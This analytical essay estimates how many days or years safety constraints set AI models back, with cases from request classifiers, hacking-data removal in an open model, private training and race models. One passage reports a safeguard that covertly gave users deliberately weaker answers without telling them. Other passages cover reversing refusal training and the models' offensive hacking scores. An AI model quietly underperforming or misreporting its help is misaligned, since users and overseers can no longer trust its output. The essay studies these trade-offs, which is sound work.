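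But release dates understate how far apart the models were. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, Mythos 5 scored 78 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 40 percent, according to The Decoder. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April, scored 69 percent, so Opus 4.8 was already well behind in hacking when it came out in May. The capability lag for hacking requests was at least two months and may have been much longer. The next table shows how the result changes with the lag and with the share of requests diverted. The six-month lag is an assumption.

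| Share of requests diverted | Gap of 1 month | Gap of 2 months | Gap of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (upper limit for the average user) | 1.5 days | 3 days | 9 days |
| 75% | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 4.5 months |
| 100% | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |

Few users would experience the average lag. A novelist or an accountant might never trigger the safeguards and would have no lag. A biologist's lag would be close to the figure in the bottom row, because Anthropic chose to divert most requests about biology and chemistry until it could make the classifiers more precise. It also planned to give some researchers access without those safeguards, which would remove the lag only for them.

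The share can also change from one month to the next. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and brought it back on July 1 with a new classifier. Montti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the classifier could cause more false alarms. According to the technology blog Rentier Digital, the makers of BridgeBench, a test of programming skill, repeated it the day after the model returned, and Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The safeguards had sent 9 of the 12 tasks to Opus 4.8, and the testers scored all nine as zero.

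The 75 percent in the table comes from twelve tasks, too few to estimate the share for debugging in general. Scoring the diverted tasks as zero also exaggerates the loss, since users would have received Opus 4.8's answers. A fairer test would score the answer the user receives.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several other independent testers also could not fully evaluate the model, because it refused some of their prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The article points out that turning the safeguards off would not solve the problem, because the score would then describe a model that the public can't use. A score with the safeguards on can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

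Fortune (2026) reported that one safeguard in Fable 5 was designed to give deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing AI without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Even if those answers were a full year behind, they would add about 0.1 days to the average lag. But a researcher who asked such questions every day could not have known which answers were weaker, and outsiders could not have measured the gap from the notices that Fable 5 displayed.

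Anthropic has kept the approach for later models. It also checks every request to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the same kind of switch for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, now get no answer from any model, so there is no age gap between models to multiply.

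## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking data from training

Anthropic's filters protect a model only while Anthropic runs it. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without such filters, and AISI notes that they can often easily reverse refusal training too. A developer who plans to publish the weights can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill in the first place, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched the model on October 23, 2026, and published its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on November 4, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

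### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the further training added much more reinforcement learning, on tasks from hundreds of fields. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

As this training grew, so did the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot attributed part of the rise to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's main and final training, and the rest to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

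It then measured the effect with an internal test of exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The flaws were recently disclosed ones in software such as the Linux kernel, and the software's usual defences were on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It solves the task if, within three attempts, it can make the target run any code it chooses. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

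| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, built without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The unfiltered build is an unconstrained counterpart, and developers rarely publish results for one at this scale. Training it means repeating part of a very expensive process for a model the company does not intend to release. Without it, outsiders could have compared K3.1 Pro only with K3 and rival models, and would have seen a hacking score that had more than doubled, with no sign that the removal had any effect. The two builds may differ in more than the filtering, since Moonshot gave no details of the data or compute.

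Removing the security data reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth, and the released model still gained 47.7 points. Much of that gain probably came from general practice at coding and long tasks, along with whatever K3 had already learned about security.

### Converting the loss into days

K3 came out on July 16, 99 days before K3.1 Pro. The formula used for refusal training, with K3 as the older model, gives

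99 × (90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 16 days

This assumes that the score rose by the same number of percentage points every day. But scores usually rise more slowly as they approach 100 percent, because only the hardest tasks are left. The formula behind Epoch AI's index allows for this. Under that formula, the quantity that rises in a straight line with capability is the log-odds of the score p:

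log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are −0.69 for K3, 1.45 for the released model and 2.25 for the unfiltered build, so the lag is

99 × (2.25 − 1.45) / (2.25 + 0.69) ≈ 27 days

The longer figure is the better estimate because going from 81.0 to 90.5 percent halves the number of failures, which is a bigger step than going from 40 to 49.5 percent. The three attempts complicate the calculation slightly. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, the three models would solve about 13, 43 and 54 percent of tasks on a single attempt, and using the log-odds of those rates gives 22 days.

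All these figures assume steady progress between the two releases. Maier reports that hacking skill rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up the training, but it may not have risen steadily over time. If the whole improvement came from a training run in the last 45 days, the log-odds method would give a lag of 12 days instead of 27. Without interpolation, the lag is zero, because the first Kimi model to pass 81 percent was the unfiltered build.

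At half Moonshot's pace, the same scores would have given a lag of 54 days.

### Two tasks out of 21

The test was probably very small. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). This would almost never happen by chance with such a small number, so the test very likely had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21.

The unfiltered build solved 19 of the 21 tasks and the released model solved 17. If the two builds were equally skilled and their results differed on only two tasks, both differences would favour the unfiltered build a quarter of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that removing the hacking data reduced hacking skill at all, although one would expect it to.

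Solving one task more or fewer would also change the lag considerably. The log-odds method would give 15 days if the released model had solved 18 tasks and 37 days if it had solved 16. This uncertainty is larger than the difference between the two methods' results.

By Moonshot's count, removing the hacking data took K3.1 Pro from only one task ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to one task behind it. If so, attackers could already download a model that did slightly better on this test, and the removal would have denied them very little. But it would also have kept Moonshot from setting a new record for open models.

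Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, an independent test, put the two models in the opposite order. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 64 percent for K3.1 Pro, 57 for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 41 for K3. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, another security test, K3 scored 58 percent and K3.1 Pro scored 95. These results support Moonshot's statement that the released model is much better at hacking than K3. They can't show how removing the hacking data affected the model, because Artificial Analysis did not have the unfiltered build.

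### The effect on ordinary programming

Moonshot wanted the model to get worse at hacking, so that loss is a benefit of the constraint. Any loss in ordinary programming ability would be an unintended downside. Some loss is plausible, since programmers also need to understand memory errors and unsafe inputs when they debug their own code.

Moonshot compared its two builds on hacking but published general coding scores only for the released one. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent and K3 scored 55.95 percent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 despite the removal of hacking data, but the unfiltered build might have improved more.

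Since K3.1 Pro beat K3 on these tests, any lag in general coding is shorter than 99 days, if progress was steady. A small loss could still matter. If the unfiltered build scored two points higher than K3.1 Pro on the long coding tasks, the lag would be 27 days by the straight-line formula. On Artificial Analysis's run of Terminal-Bench, where Kimi rose from 13 to 67 percent, a two-point gap would mean a lag of only three and a half days. The unfiltered build's scores on both tests would show how large the lag is, and Moonshot could publish them without giving attackers anything useful.

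### Filtering data before training begins

In a smaller controlled experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch with and without text about biological threats. It found no loss in unrelated abilities when the text was filtered out. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute. For a compute penalty k of 1.01, the formula L = ln k / ln g gives a lag of less than two days if the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about three days if it grows threefold.

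The experiment also tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times better than existing safeguards added after the main training. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with a search tool could get around part of the protection.

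K3.1 Pro differs from those models, so both findings are less certain to apply to it. Moonshot filtered the additional training data that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, but the new model kept what K3 had already learned. It is harder to teach a model something it never learned than to restore knowledge that later training didn't strengthen.

The subject matter also differs. Much of the danger in biology lies in specialised facts, which a developer can remove without affecting most other subjects, whereas hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. This overlap makes it harder to remove hacking skill and easier to damage useful skills by accident, which is consistent with the small drop on Moonshot's test. It also means that the lack of a general loss in *Deep Ignorance* is weak evidence that a coding model four hundred times larger would avoid one.

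No published test shows whether further training on security data would restore K3.1 Pro's lost skill. An attacker would not have to restore much, since the released model already solves 81 percent of the tasks. A simple test would be to train the released model on security material and measure how much it takes to reach 90.5 percent. If a few days of training on one machine were enough, removing the data would delay a capable attacker by only that long, regardless of the lag in Moonshot's own comparison.

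### A lag as a release rule

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also quotes Moonshot's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot adds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot presents this lag as a fact about K3.1 Pro, and it is unclear whether later models must meet the same standard. If they must, a minimum lag behind closed models would be a condition of release.

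In that case the lag is itself the safety measure, because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers can use an equally capable model that nobody monitors. AISI calls this preparation time. A longer lag is therefore safer, whereas developers of VaultGemma or a robust image classifier accept a lag to gain something else and want it to be as short as possible. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders directly, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

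Removing data contributes little to a three-month lag. At Moonshot's pace between K3 and K3.1 Pro, removal alone would have had to cut the model's score from 90.5 to about 39 percent, close to K3's score, to set it back three months. Most of the lag has to come from the usual gap between open and closed models. If Moonshot caught up with the closed frontier, it would need a far stronger filter or would have to withhold the weights to maintain the lag.

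Independent tests can check the rule better than they can check the filter. In July, the British and American governments tested K3 together. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used for earlier models, while the best American models reached 28.5. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

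AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports the first such results for the new model. AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network, attacker starts inside | completed in 3 of 10 attempts | completed in 2 of 10 |
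| The same with stricter security, attacker starts outside | completed in 1 of 10 | none completed, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | none of 12 | none of 12 |

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 136 days before Kimi's launch, so the lag is about four and a half months, or almost five if measured to the publication of the weights. Both figures exceed three months. AISI made too few attempts to rule out modest differences between the models, and it did not test exploit development, the skill in Moonshot's own comparison.

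It is less clear whether K3.1 Pro meets the rule as worded. Moonshot says the model remains behind the older closed models, but AISI found it level with Mythos 5. The word "public" is also ambiguous. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 and filters Fable 5, so the general public never had Mythos 5's full hacking ability before a comparable open model appeared. A usable rule would have to specify whether the three months start when a company announces a model, when selected partners get it, or when anyone can use the relevant skill.

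Kimi's lag falls within AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, so removing hacking data from its training did not visibly lengthen the lag. Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, so an attacker would not need a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost only about $42 in computing at Moonshot's prices.

A rule based on lag sets no upper limit on what an open model may do, because the permitted level rises with the closed frontier, three months later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into the well-secured network in every run it completed, while Kimi and Mythos 5 never did. Three months after Astra's public release, the rule would let Moonshot publish a model almost as capable. AISI expects open models to reach the current closed frontier during 2027.

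## Whether the lag shrinks or grows with scale

The lags measured so far range from a few days for request filters to about fourteen years for robust image classifiers, but each applies to a constrained model at one date. A developer planning a larger model also needs to know whether its lag will be longer or shorter. The developer can calculate this from L = ln k / ln g if they know how the compute penalty k changes as compute grows.

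### Four patterns

Suppose the effective compute of the best unconstrained models grows by a factor of g each year, and a developer working under a constraint keeps up with the spending of the developers who build them.

If the penalty and the frontier's growth rate are both constant, the lag stays the same. At k = 10 and g = 10, it is one year now and will still be one year a decade from now. If the frontier speeds up to g = 50, the lag falls to 0.6 years, even though the constraint still wastes nine-tenths of the compute. The full drop takes 0.6 years to appear, because until then the lag includes some time from before the speed-up.

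With a growing penalty, k rises as a power of C, the effective compute the developer spends:

k = a · C^β

Since C grows by a factor of g each year, ln k grows by β · ln g, and the lag grows by β years each year. If β = 0.2, g = 10 and k starts at 10, then after five years k is 100 and the lag has grown from one year to two. With g = 3, the lag would grow from 2.1 years to 3.1 over the same period, so the yearly increase does not depend on the frontier's pace.

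The penalty grows with scale when constrained models gain less from extra compute. If their loss falls with compute C as C^(−a) and the loss of unconstrained models falls as C^(−b), an unconstrained model needs compute proportional to C^(a/b) to reach the same loss, so β = 1 − a/b.

On a plateau, the constrained model stops improving, so the lag grows by one year each year. With g = 10, a lag of three years means k = 1,000. Two years later the lag is five years and k is 100,000, because the developer has used a hundred times as much compute for the same result. No amount of compute would bring the constrained model to the current frontier, so dating the matching model directly is safer than calculating the lag from k.

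If better safety methods cut the penalty k by a factor of h each year, the lag falls by ln h / ln g years each year. At k = 100, g = 10 and h = 2, the lag starts at 2.0 years and falls to 1.1 years after three years. It reaches zero after ln 100 / ln 2 ≈ 6.6 years, whatever g is. It can fall below zero only if the safety method makes the model better at its ordinary tasks.

A penalty can grow with compute while researchers also find better methods. The yearly change in the lag is then

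β − ln h / ln g

so the lag shrinks only if h is larger than g^β. At β = 0.2, safety methods have to cut the penalty by a factor of 1.6 a year when the frontier grows tenfold, and by 2.2 when it grows fiftyfold. On a plateau, where β is in effect 1, they have to improve by the whole factor g.

### Which pattern each case follows

| Case | Constraint | Date | Lag | Pattern | Evidence for the pattern |
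|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private image classifiers, no public photographs | Differential privacy, ε = 8 | June 2023 | About 11 years, and about 14 by early 2026 | Plateau since 2023 | Moderate: long record, one benchmark |
| VaultGemma | Differential privacy, ε ≤ 2 | September 2025 | About 6 years | Plateau if the data is fixed | Weak: one large model and small experiments |
| Robust image classifiers under attack | Adversarial training | June 2024 | About 14 years | Growing penalty or plateau | Moderate: several records, one benchmark |
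| Robust image classifiers on ordinary images | Adversarial training | April 2024 | 8 to 12 years | Undecided | Weak: dates too imprecise |
| s1.1 reasoning models | Refusal training | 2025–2026 | None to more than 5 months | No steady relation to size | Moderate |
| Anthropic's request classifiers | Filters | 2025–2026 | Ten weeks, then three days | Falling penalty | Weak: two versions, one company |
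| Claude Fable 5 | Some requests diverted to an older model | June 2026 | At most 1.5 days on average | Undecided | One release |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking data removed | October 2026 | About 16 to 27 days in hacking | Undecided | Very weak: probably 21 tasks |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | Biology text removed | 2025 | Two to three days | Undecided | One model size |

Private training on fixed data comes closest to a plateau, because of the critical compute budget that McKenna and colleagues found. Google is more hopeful, arguing in *VaultGemma* that researchers can systematically narrow the gap to ordinary models. On fixed data, this would require methods that cut k by more than g every year. Switching to better training settings saves compute only once. It is unknown how the lag would change if the data also grew, because there is no second private language model of VaultGemma's size to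 compare it with.

For robust image classifiers, the lag under attack grew from about 8 years in 2017 to 14 in 2024, or nearly 0.9 years per year. That fits a growing penalty with a β of about 0.9, but it is hard to distinguish from a plateau with occasional improvements. If robust accuracy has a ceiling near 90 percent, the plateau will eventually be the right description.

The lag may be growing because the constrained developers' compute budgets have fallen behind, even if the penalty k has not grown. If the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the constrained developers' grows only threefold, the lag grows by 1 − ln 3 / ln 10 ≈ 0.5 years each year at a constant k. The best robust classifier of 2024 was trained with roughly as much compute as GPT-2 was in 2019, so a small budget may explain part of its lag. Separating the two causes would require training an unconstrained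 counterpart to each record holder with the same compute.

Anthropic's filters are the clearest example of a falling penalty, since their overhead almost disappeared between two versions. The overhead can't fall much further, because it can't go below zero. It could rise again if attackers improve and the developers need larger classifiers to stop them.

The harm from refusal training shows no consistent relation to model size. Zahraei and colleagues found that excess refusals did not track size, while Bai and colleagues found that RLHF harmed mainly the smaller models they tested. After training on safety data rewritten by Xie and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model lost 9 points of reasoning accuracy and the 32-billion-parameter one lost 8, on slightly different tests. The choice of training recipe changed the loss far more than model size did.

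The evidence on removing data is too limited to show whether the lag shrinks or grows with scale, because Moonshot compared two builds of one model and *Deep Ignorance* compared models of a single size. Anthropic can change Fable 5's lag from one week to the next by diverting fewer requests or choosing a newer substitute, without training a model of a different size.

### Measuring the penalty at several sizes

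The direct way to find β is to apply the same constraint to models of several sizes. Few researchers have done so. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size. Most related comparisons covered two to five sizes.

Canale models the effort for each kind of risk as a power of model size, N^α, and compares it with a training budget that grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, safety work takes up a shrinking share of the budget, and k approaches 1. If α equals 1, k is constant. If α is above 1, safety work eventually takes up most of the compute. Total compute then grows as N^α, while an unconstrained developer's compute grows only in proportion to N, so the penalty grows, with β = 1 − 1/α. At α = 1.5, for example, the lag would grow by four months a year.

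To estimate α, Canale reanalysed public data on language models in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained the models to recognise spam and then to resist an automated attack. The compute needed to cut the attack's success rate to 10 percent grew as N^0.60 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of the original training compute, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. If this compute were the only loss, the lag at g = 10 would fall from half a day to about an hour.

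This result is very different from the one for image classifiers, and it covers an easier problem. The models only had to spot spam, and the defence was added after the main training and only had to work against one type of attack. The smaller models also trained for more rounds than the larger ones, so the exponent may be underestimated. For the four smallest models, which all trained in the same way, the estimate is 0.25, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87. When the models trained against a weaker attack instead, none reached the target.

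Canale also trained seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to correct several kinds of bad behaviour. The compute needed to reduce false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05), while the compute needed to correct risky stated preferences, such as wanting power, grew with an exponent of 0.48. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the exponent was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to place it clearly below 1. Canale counted a correction as successful only if general knowledge scores fell by no more than two points, so these figures measure the compute needed to correct a model and don't show how much capability it would lose under a stricter target.

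Even a good fit on small models can mislead. Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, the exponent rises with size because the fastest-growing part gradually dominates. For example, correcting one fault might take 100 units of effort in a small model and grow as N^0.5, while correcting another takes 1 unit and grows as N^1.2.

| Size | First fault | Second fault | Total | Exponent since the previous row |
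|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 100 | 1,000 | 251 | 1,251 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 63,096 | 73,096 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 15.8 million | 15.9 million | 1.17 |

Researchers who tested only the two smallest sizes would conclude that safety gets relatively easier with scale. In some of Canale's Qwen experiments, the exponents rose towards 1 at the largest sizes. Testing only small models can also lead to the opposite error when a fault disappears in larger ones. Researchers who saw only the small models tested by Bai and colleagues would have expected a loss at every size.

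The best evidence for a constant penalty comes from a constraint meant to make models easier to understand. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added a layer that breaks each prediction down into contributions from concepts people can recognise. They trained two types of language model with and without this layer, at four compute budgets spanning three orders of magnitude. They conclude that the layer adds a small penalty that stays the same as scale increases.

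Madsen and colleagues' results are also compatible with a penalty that shrinks as compute grows. For models that predict the next token, loss fell as C^(−0.070) with the layer and as C^(−0.060) without it. Taken literally, these exponents give β = 1 − 0.070/0.060 ≈ −0.17. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly an artefact, because the list of concepts was the same length for every model and affected the smallest ones most.

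The researchers work for Guide Labs, which built the models. They also trained a larger model with 8 billion parameters, and its loss was 2.72, compared with the 2.61 they had predicted from small models. At the slope they measured, that 0.11 difference equals a factor of about 1.8 in compute, or three months of lag at g = 10.

### Compounding from one generation to the next

The four patterns treat each model as a separate project. But developers may use each generation of AI to help align the next, and a model that has lost capability to its own safety training will do that work less efficiently. Leike warns in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that performance taxes can then compound across generations.

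In Leike's example, the alignment work for a new system would take 1 percent of its development cost if the helper had no tax. With a tax of 1,000 percent, the helper needs eleven times as much compute for the same work, so the share rises to 11 percent, which a developer could accept. But the example holds only if the new system's own tax is not much higher than the helper's, because the new system will be the next helper.

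If the multiplier of eleven doubles with each generation, alignment work rises from 11 percent of development cost to 22, 44 and 88 percent, and in the fifth generation it costs 1.8 times as much as everything else. If the multiplier stays at eleven, the share stays at 11 percent. More generally, the share doesn't grow as long as the multiplier rises no faster than the share before the multiplier is applied falls. If each generation needed half as much alignment work relative to its development cost as the previous one, the share would stay at 11 percent even with a doubling multiplier.

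A developer who builds each model by training the previous one further, or by training on its answers, may also carry over some of the capability loss from safety training. If every generation doubles k and a new generation appears every six months, k grows fourfold a year. At g = 10, the lag then grows by ln 4 / ln 10 ≈ 0.6 years each year. If the developer instead starts each generation from a fresh, unconstrained model, k stays at 2 and the lag stays at 0.3 years.

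Leike also considers a scenario with no such chain, in which AI systems need to solve alignment only once and the solution works for all later models. The outcome then depends on whether humanity can commit the total resources needed to find it in time. None of the cases in the table can show which description is closer to the truth, because none follows a series of models in which each helped to align the next.

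### Why a lag measured on a small model does not carry over

The frontier growth rate g may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer parts improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements together, including the Transformer design itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the type of network commonly used for language models before 2017. The total was still below 100-fold after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team had not tested.

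They then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM's disadvantage grew with compute, because its loss fell as C^(−0.067) while the Transformer's fell faster, as C^(−0.093). If a safety rule had banned Transformers, the LSTM would be the constrained model. The formula for β would then give 1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28, which means the penalty clearly grows with compute.

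| Scale | Compute penalty of using an LSTM | Lag at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models in the experiment | 7.9 | 0.9 years |
| Larger models in the experiment | 29 | 1.5 years |
| Budgets of 2017, extrapolated | 77 | 1.9 years |
| Budgets of 2023, extrapolated, against an early Transformer | 352 | 2.5 years |

A regulator who tested the imaginary ban on the smallest models would have underestimated its lag at the frontier by more than half.

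Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which become more valuable as compute grows. Much of the measured progress in algorithms therefore appeared only because developers were also spending more on compute.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. Varying the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to about 36,000. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that past progress favoured large models. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but objects that it extrapolates a trend from tiny models across five orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds some support from mixture-of-experts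 models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed this design saves a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two papers in which the saving grows with compute, reaching 7 in one and 20 in the other.

Independent experiments also suggest that progress is slower at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, about half the usual estimate of 3. For a tenfold penalty, the difference is large:

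- at 1.57 a year, the lag is ln 10 / ln 1.57 ≈ 5.1 years
- at 3 a year, it is 2.1 years
- at 10 a year, a rate that includes growing budgets, it is 1.0 year

The same penalty can therefore mean five years for a small model and one year for a frontier model.

Small models can progress quickly, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the gains at the frontier to training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold, and finds that better methods mattered much more for small, efficient models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b far outperforms GPT-3 on a general knowledge test despite using about the same training compute, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year. One likely reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Patel and Han did not test distillation.

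A private model can't be distilled from an ordinary one without weakening its privacy guarantee, because the ordinary model's answers may reveal the text it trained on. If small unconstrained models improve mainly through distillation from large ones, small private models will fall further behind than they would from the added noise alone.

The penalty from removing data may also change with scale. Forethought cites a paper which finds that filtering out low-quality text helps small models but harms large ones, so that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. This may not apply to dangerous material, which is a much smaller part of the training data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a filter that was harmless to a model with 6.9 billion parameters would also be harmless to a frontier model.

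For these reasons, VaultGemma's lag of six years at one billion parameters is not a forecast for a private frontier model. Suppose its penalty of about 1,000 is right, and a developer trains a private model with GPT-5's estimated compute, roughly 200 times as much. The lag then depends on how the penalty changes along the way and on how fast the frontier is moving:

| From VaultGemma's compute to GPT-5's | Penalty k | Lag at g = 10 | Lag at g = 50 |
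|---|---|---|---|
| Constant penalty | 1,000 | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| Growing penalty, β = 0.28 as for the LSTM | 4,450 | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |
| Plateau | 206,000 | 5.3 years | 3.1 years |

Google could narrow this range by training private models and unconstrained counterparts at three or more sizes. β would be the slope of a line fitted to ln k against ln C.

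## What a lag means for adoption

A private model at GPT-5's scale might lag by roughly two to five years. Whether any company would build one depends partly on how many customers it would lose because of that lag.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that a lag in capability would drive away many customers. Suppose several companies start with equally capable models, and one of them uses a safety method that makes its model worse at some task. Customers who need that task can move to a rival. Leike thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who connect their software to a model over the internet can switch easily. A company without rivals would also have reasons to avoid the tax, since a weaker model is worth less to its customers and each day of delay loses sales.

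Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI launched with safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. More people adopted its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer safeguards. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways too.

The same 10 percent seems much smaller when expressed as time. If the cost of running a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, a company with 10 percent higher costs offers the value for money that its rivals offered about a month ago (ln 1.1 / ln 3 ≈ 0.09 years). If a one-month lag is too long for a company to accept, competition would rule out private training, adversarial training and several recipes for refusal training.

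Leike makes an exception for AI systems that do alignment research. They don't compete for customers, so a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable.

### Spending a lead

A developer who is ahead can accept some lag and still have the best model. If the developer's lead is M months and a constraint causes a lag of L months, the remaining lead is M − L months. For example, a developer six months ahead who accepts a two-month lag is still four months ahead.

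We can also state this condition in terms of compute. Let R be the developer's lead in effective compute, so that M = ln R / ln g. Since L = ln k / ln g, the lag is shorter than the lead exactly when the compute penalty k is smaller than R. At g = 10, a six-month lead means R = 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2, so the lag stays shorter than the lead for any compute penalty below 3.2. The frontier growth rate g cancels out because faster progress shortens the lead and the lag in the same proportion.

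A growing penalty gradually uses up the lead. If the lag starts at two months and β = 0.2, it grows by 2.4 months a year and reaches six months after 20 months. On a plateau, it takes only four months to reach the same lag.

Delays reduce a developer's lead, just as a lag from safety constraints does. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. A developer with a six-month lead that waits three months and accepts a two-month lag has one month of its lead left.

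The tax may also change as the technology becomes more powerful. A safety tax function gives the safety investment needed to keep the risk acceptable at each level of capability, as a share of the investment in capability. Some problems have a lasting solution. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, for example, they could keep applying them to noisy signals with little extra effort. Other problems, such as computer security, need continuing work because each advance creates new weaknesses. Many fall in between, with a tax that rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level.

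The next table is an invented example of such a function. It counts all investment as compute, so k is 1 plus the tax.

| Invested in capability | Safety investment needed | Tax | k | Lag at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.5 months |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.5 | 2.1 months |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 300% | 4 | 7.2 months |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 1.5 | 2.1 months |

A developer with a six-month lead would fall behind its rivals only in the third row, where it would trail them by more than a month. A lead that looks ample early on may therefore be too short when the lag peaks, which is also when the developer would most need rivals to accept the same constraint.

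### A model of the race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how competing developers divide their compute between performance and safety. Each developer buys compute at a price r and spends X_p of it on performance and X_s on safety:

performance: p = B · X_p^β

safety: s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

B and A set how productive the spending is, and β and α set how fast the results grow with compute. When the safety tax, θ, is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are s to 1, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

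A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Two developers with equal performance each have a 50 percent chance. If one halves its performance for safety, its chance falls to 33 percent. If both do, each still has a 50 percent chance.

In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the probability that none of them does. With q as its chance of winning, a developer's expected payoff is

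u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and each developer loses d if there is one. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. They tested their conclusions at many settings but did not prove them.

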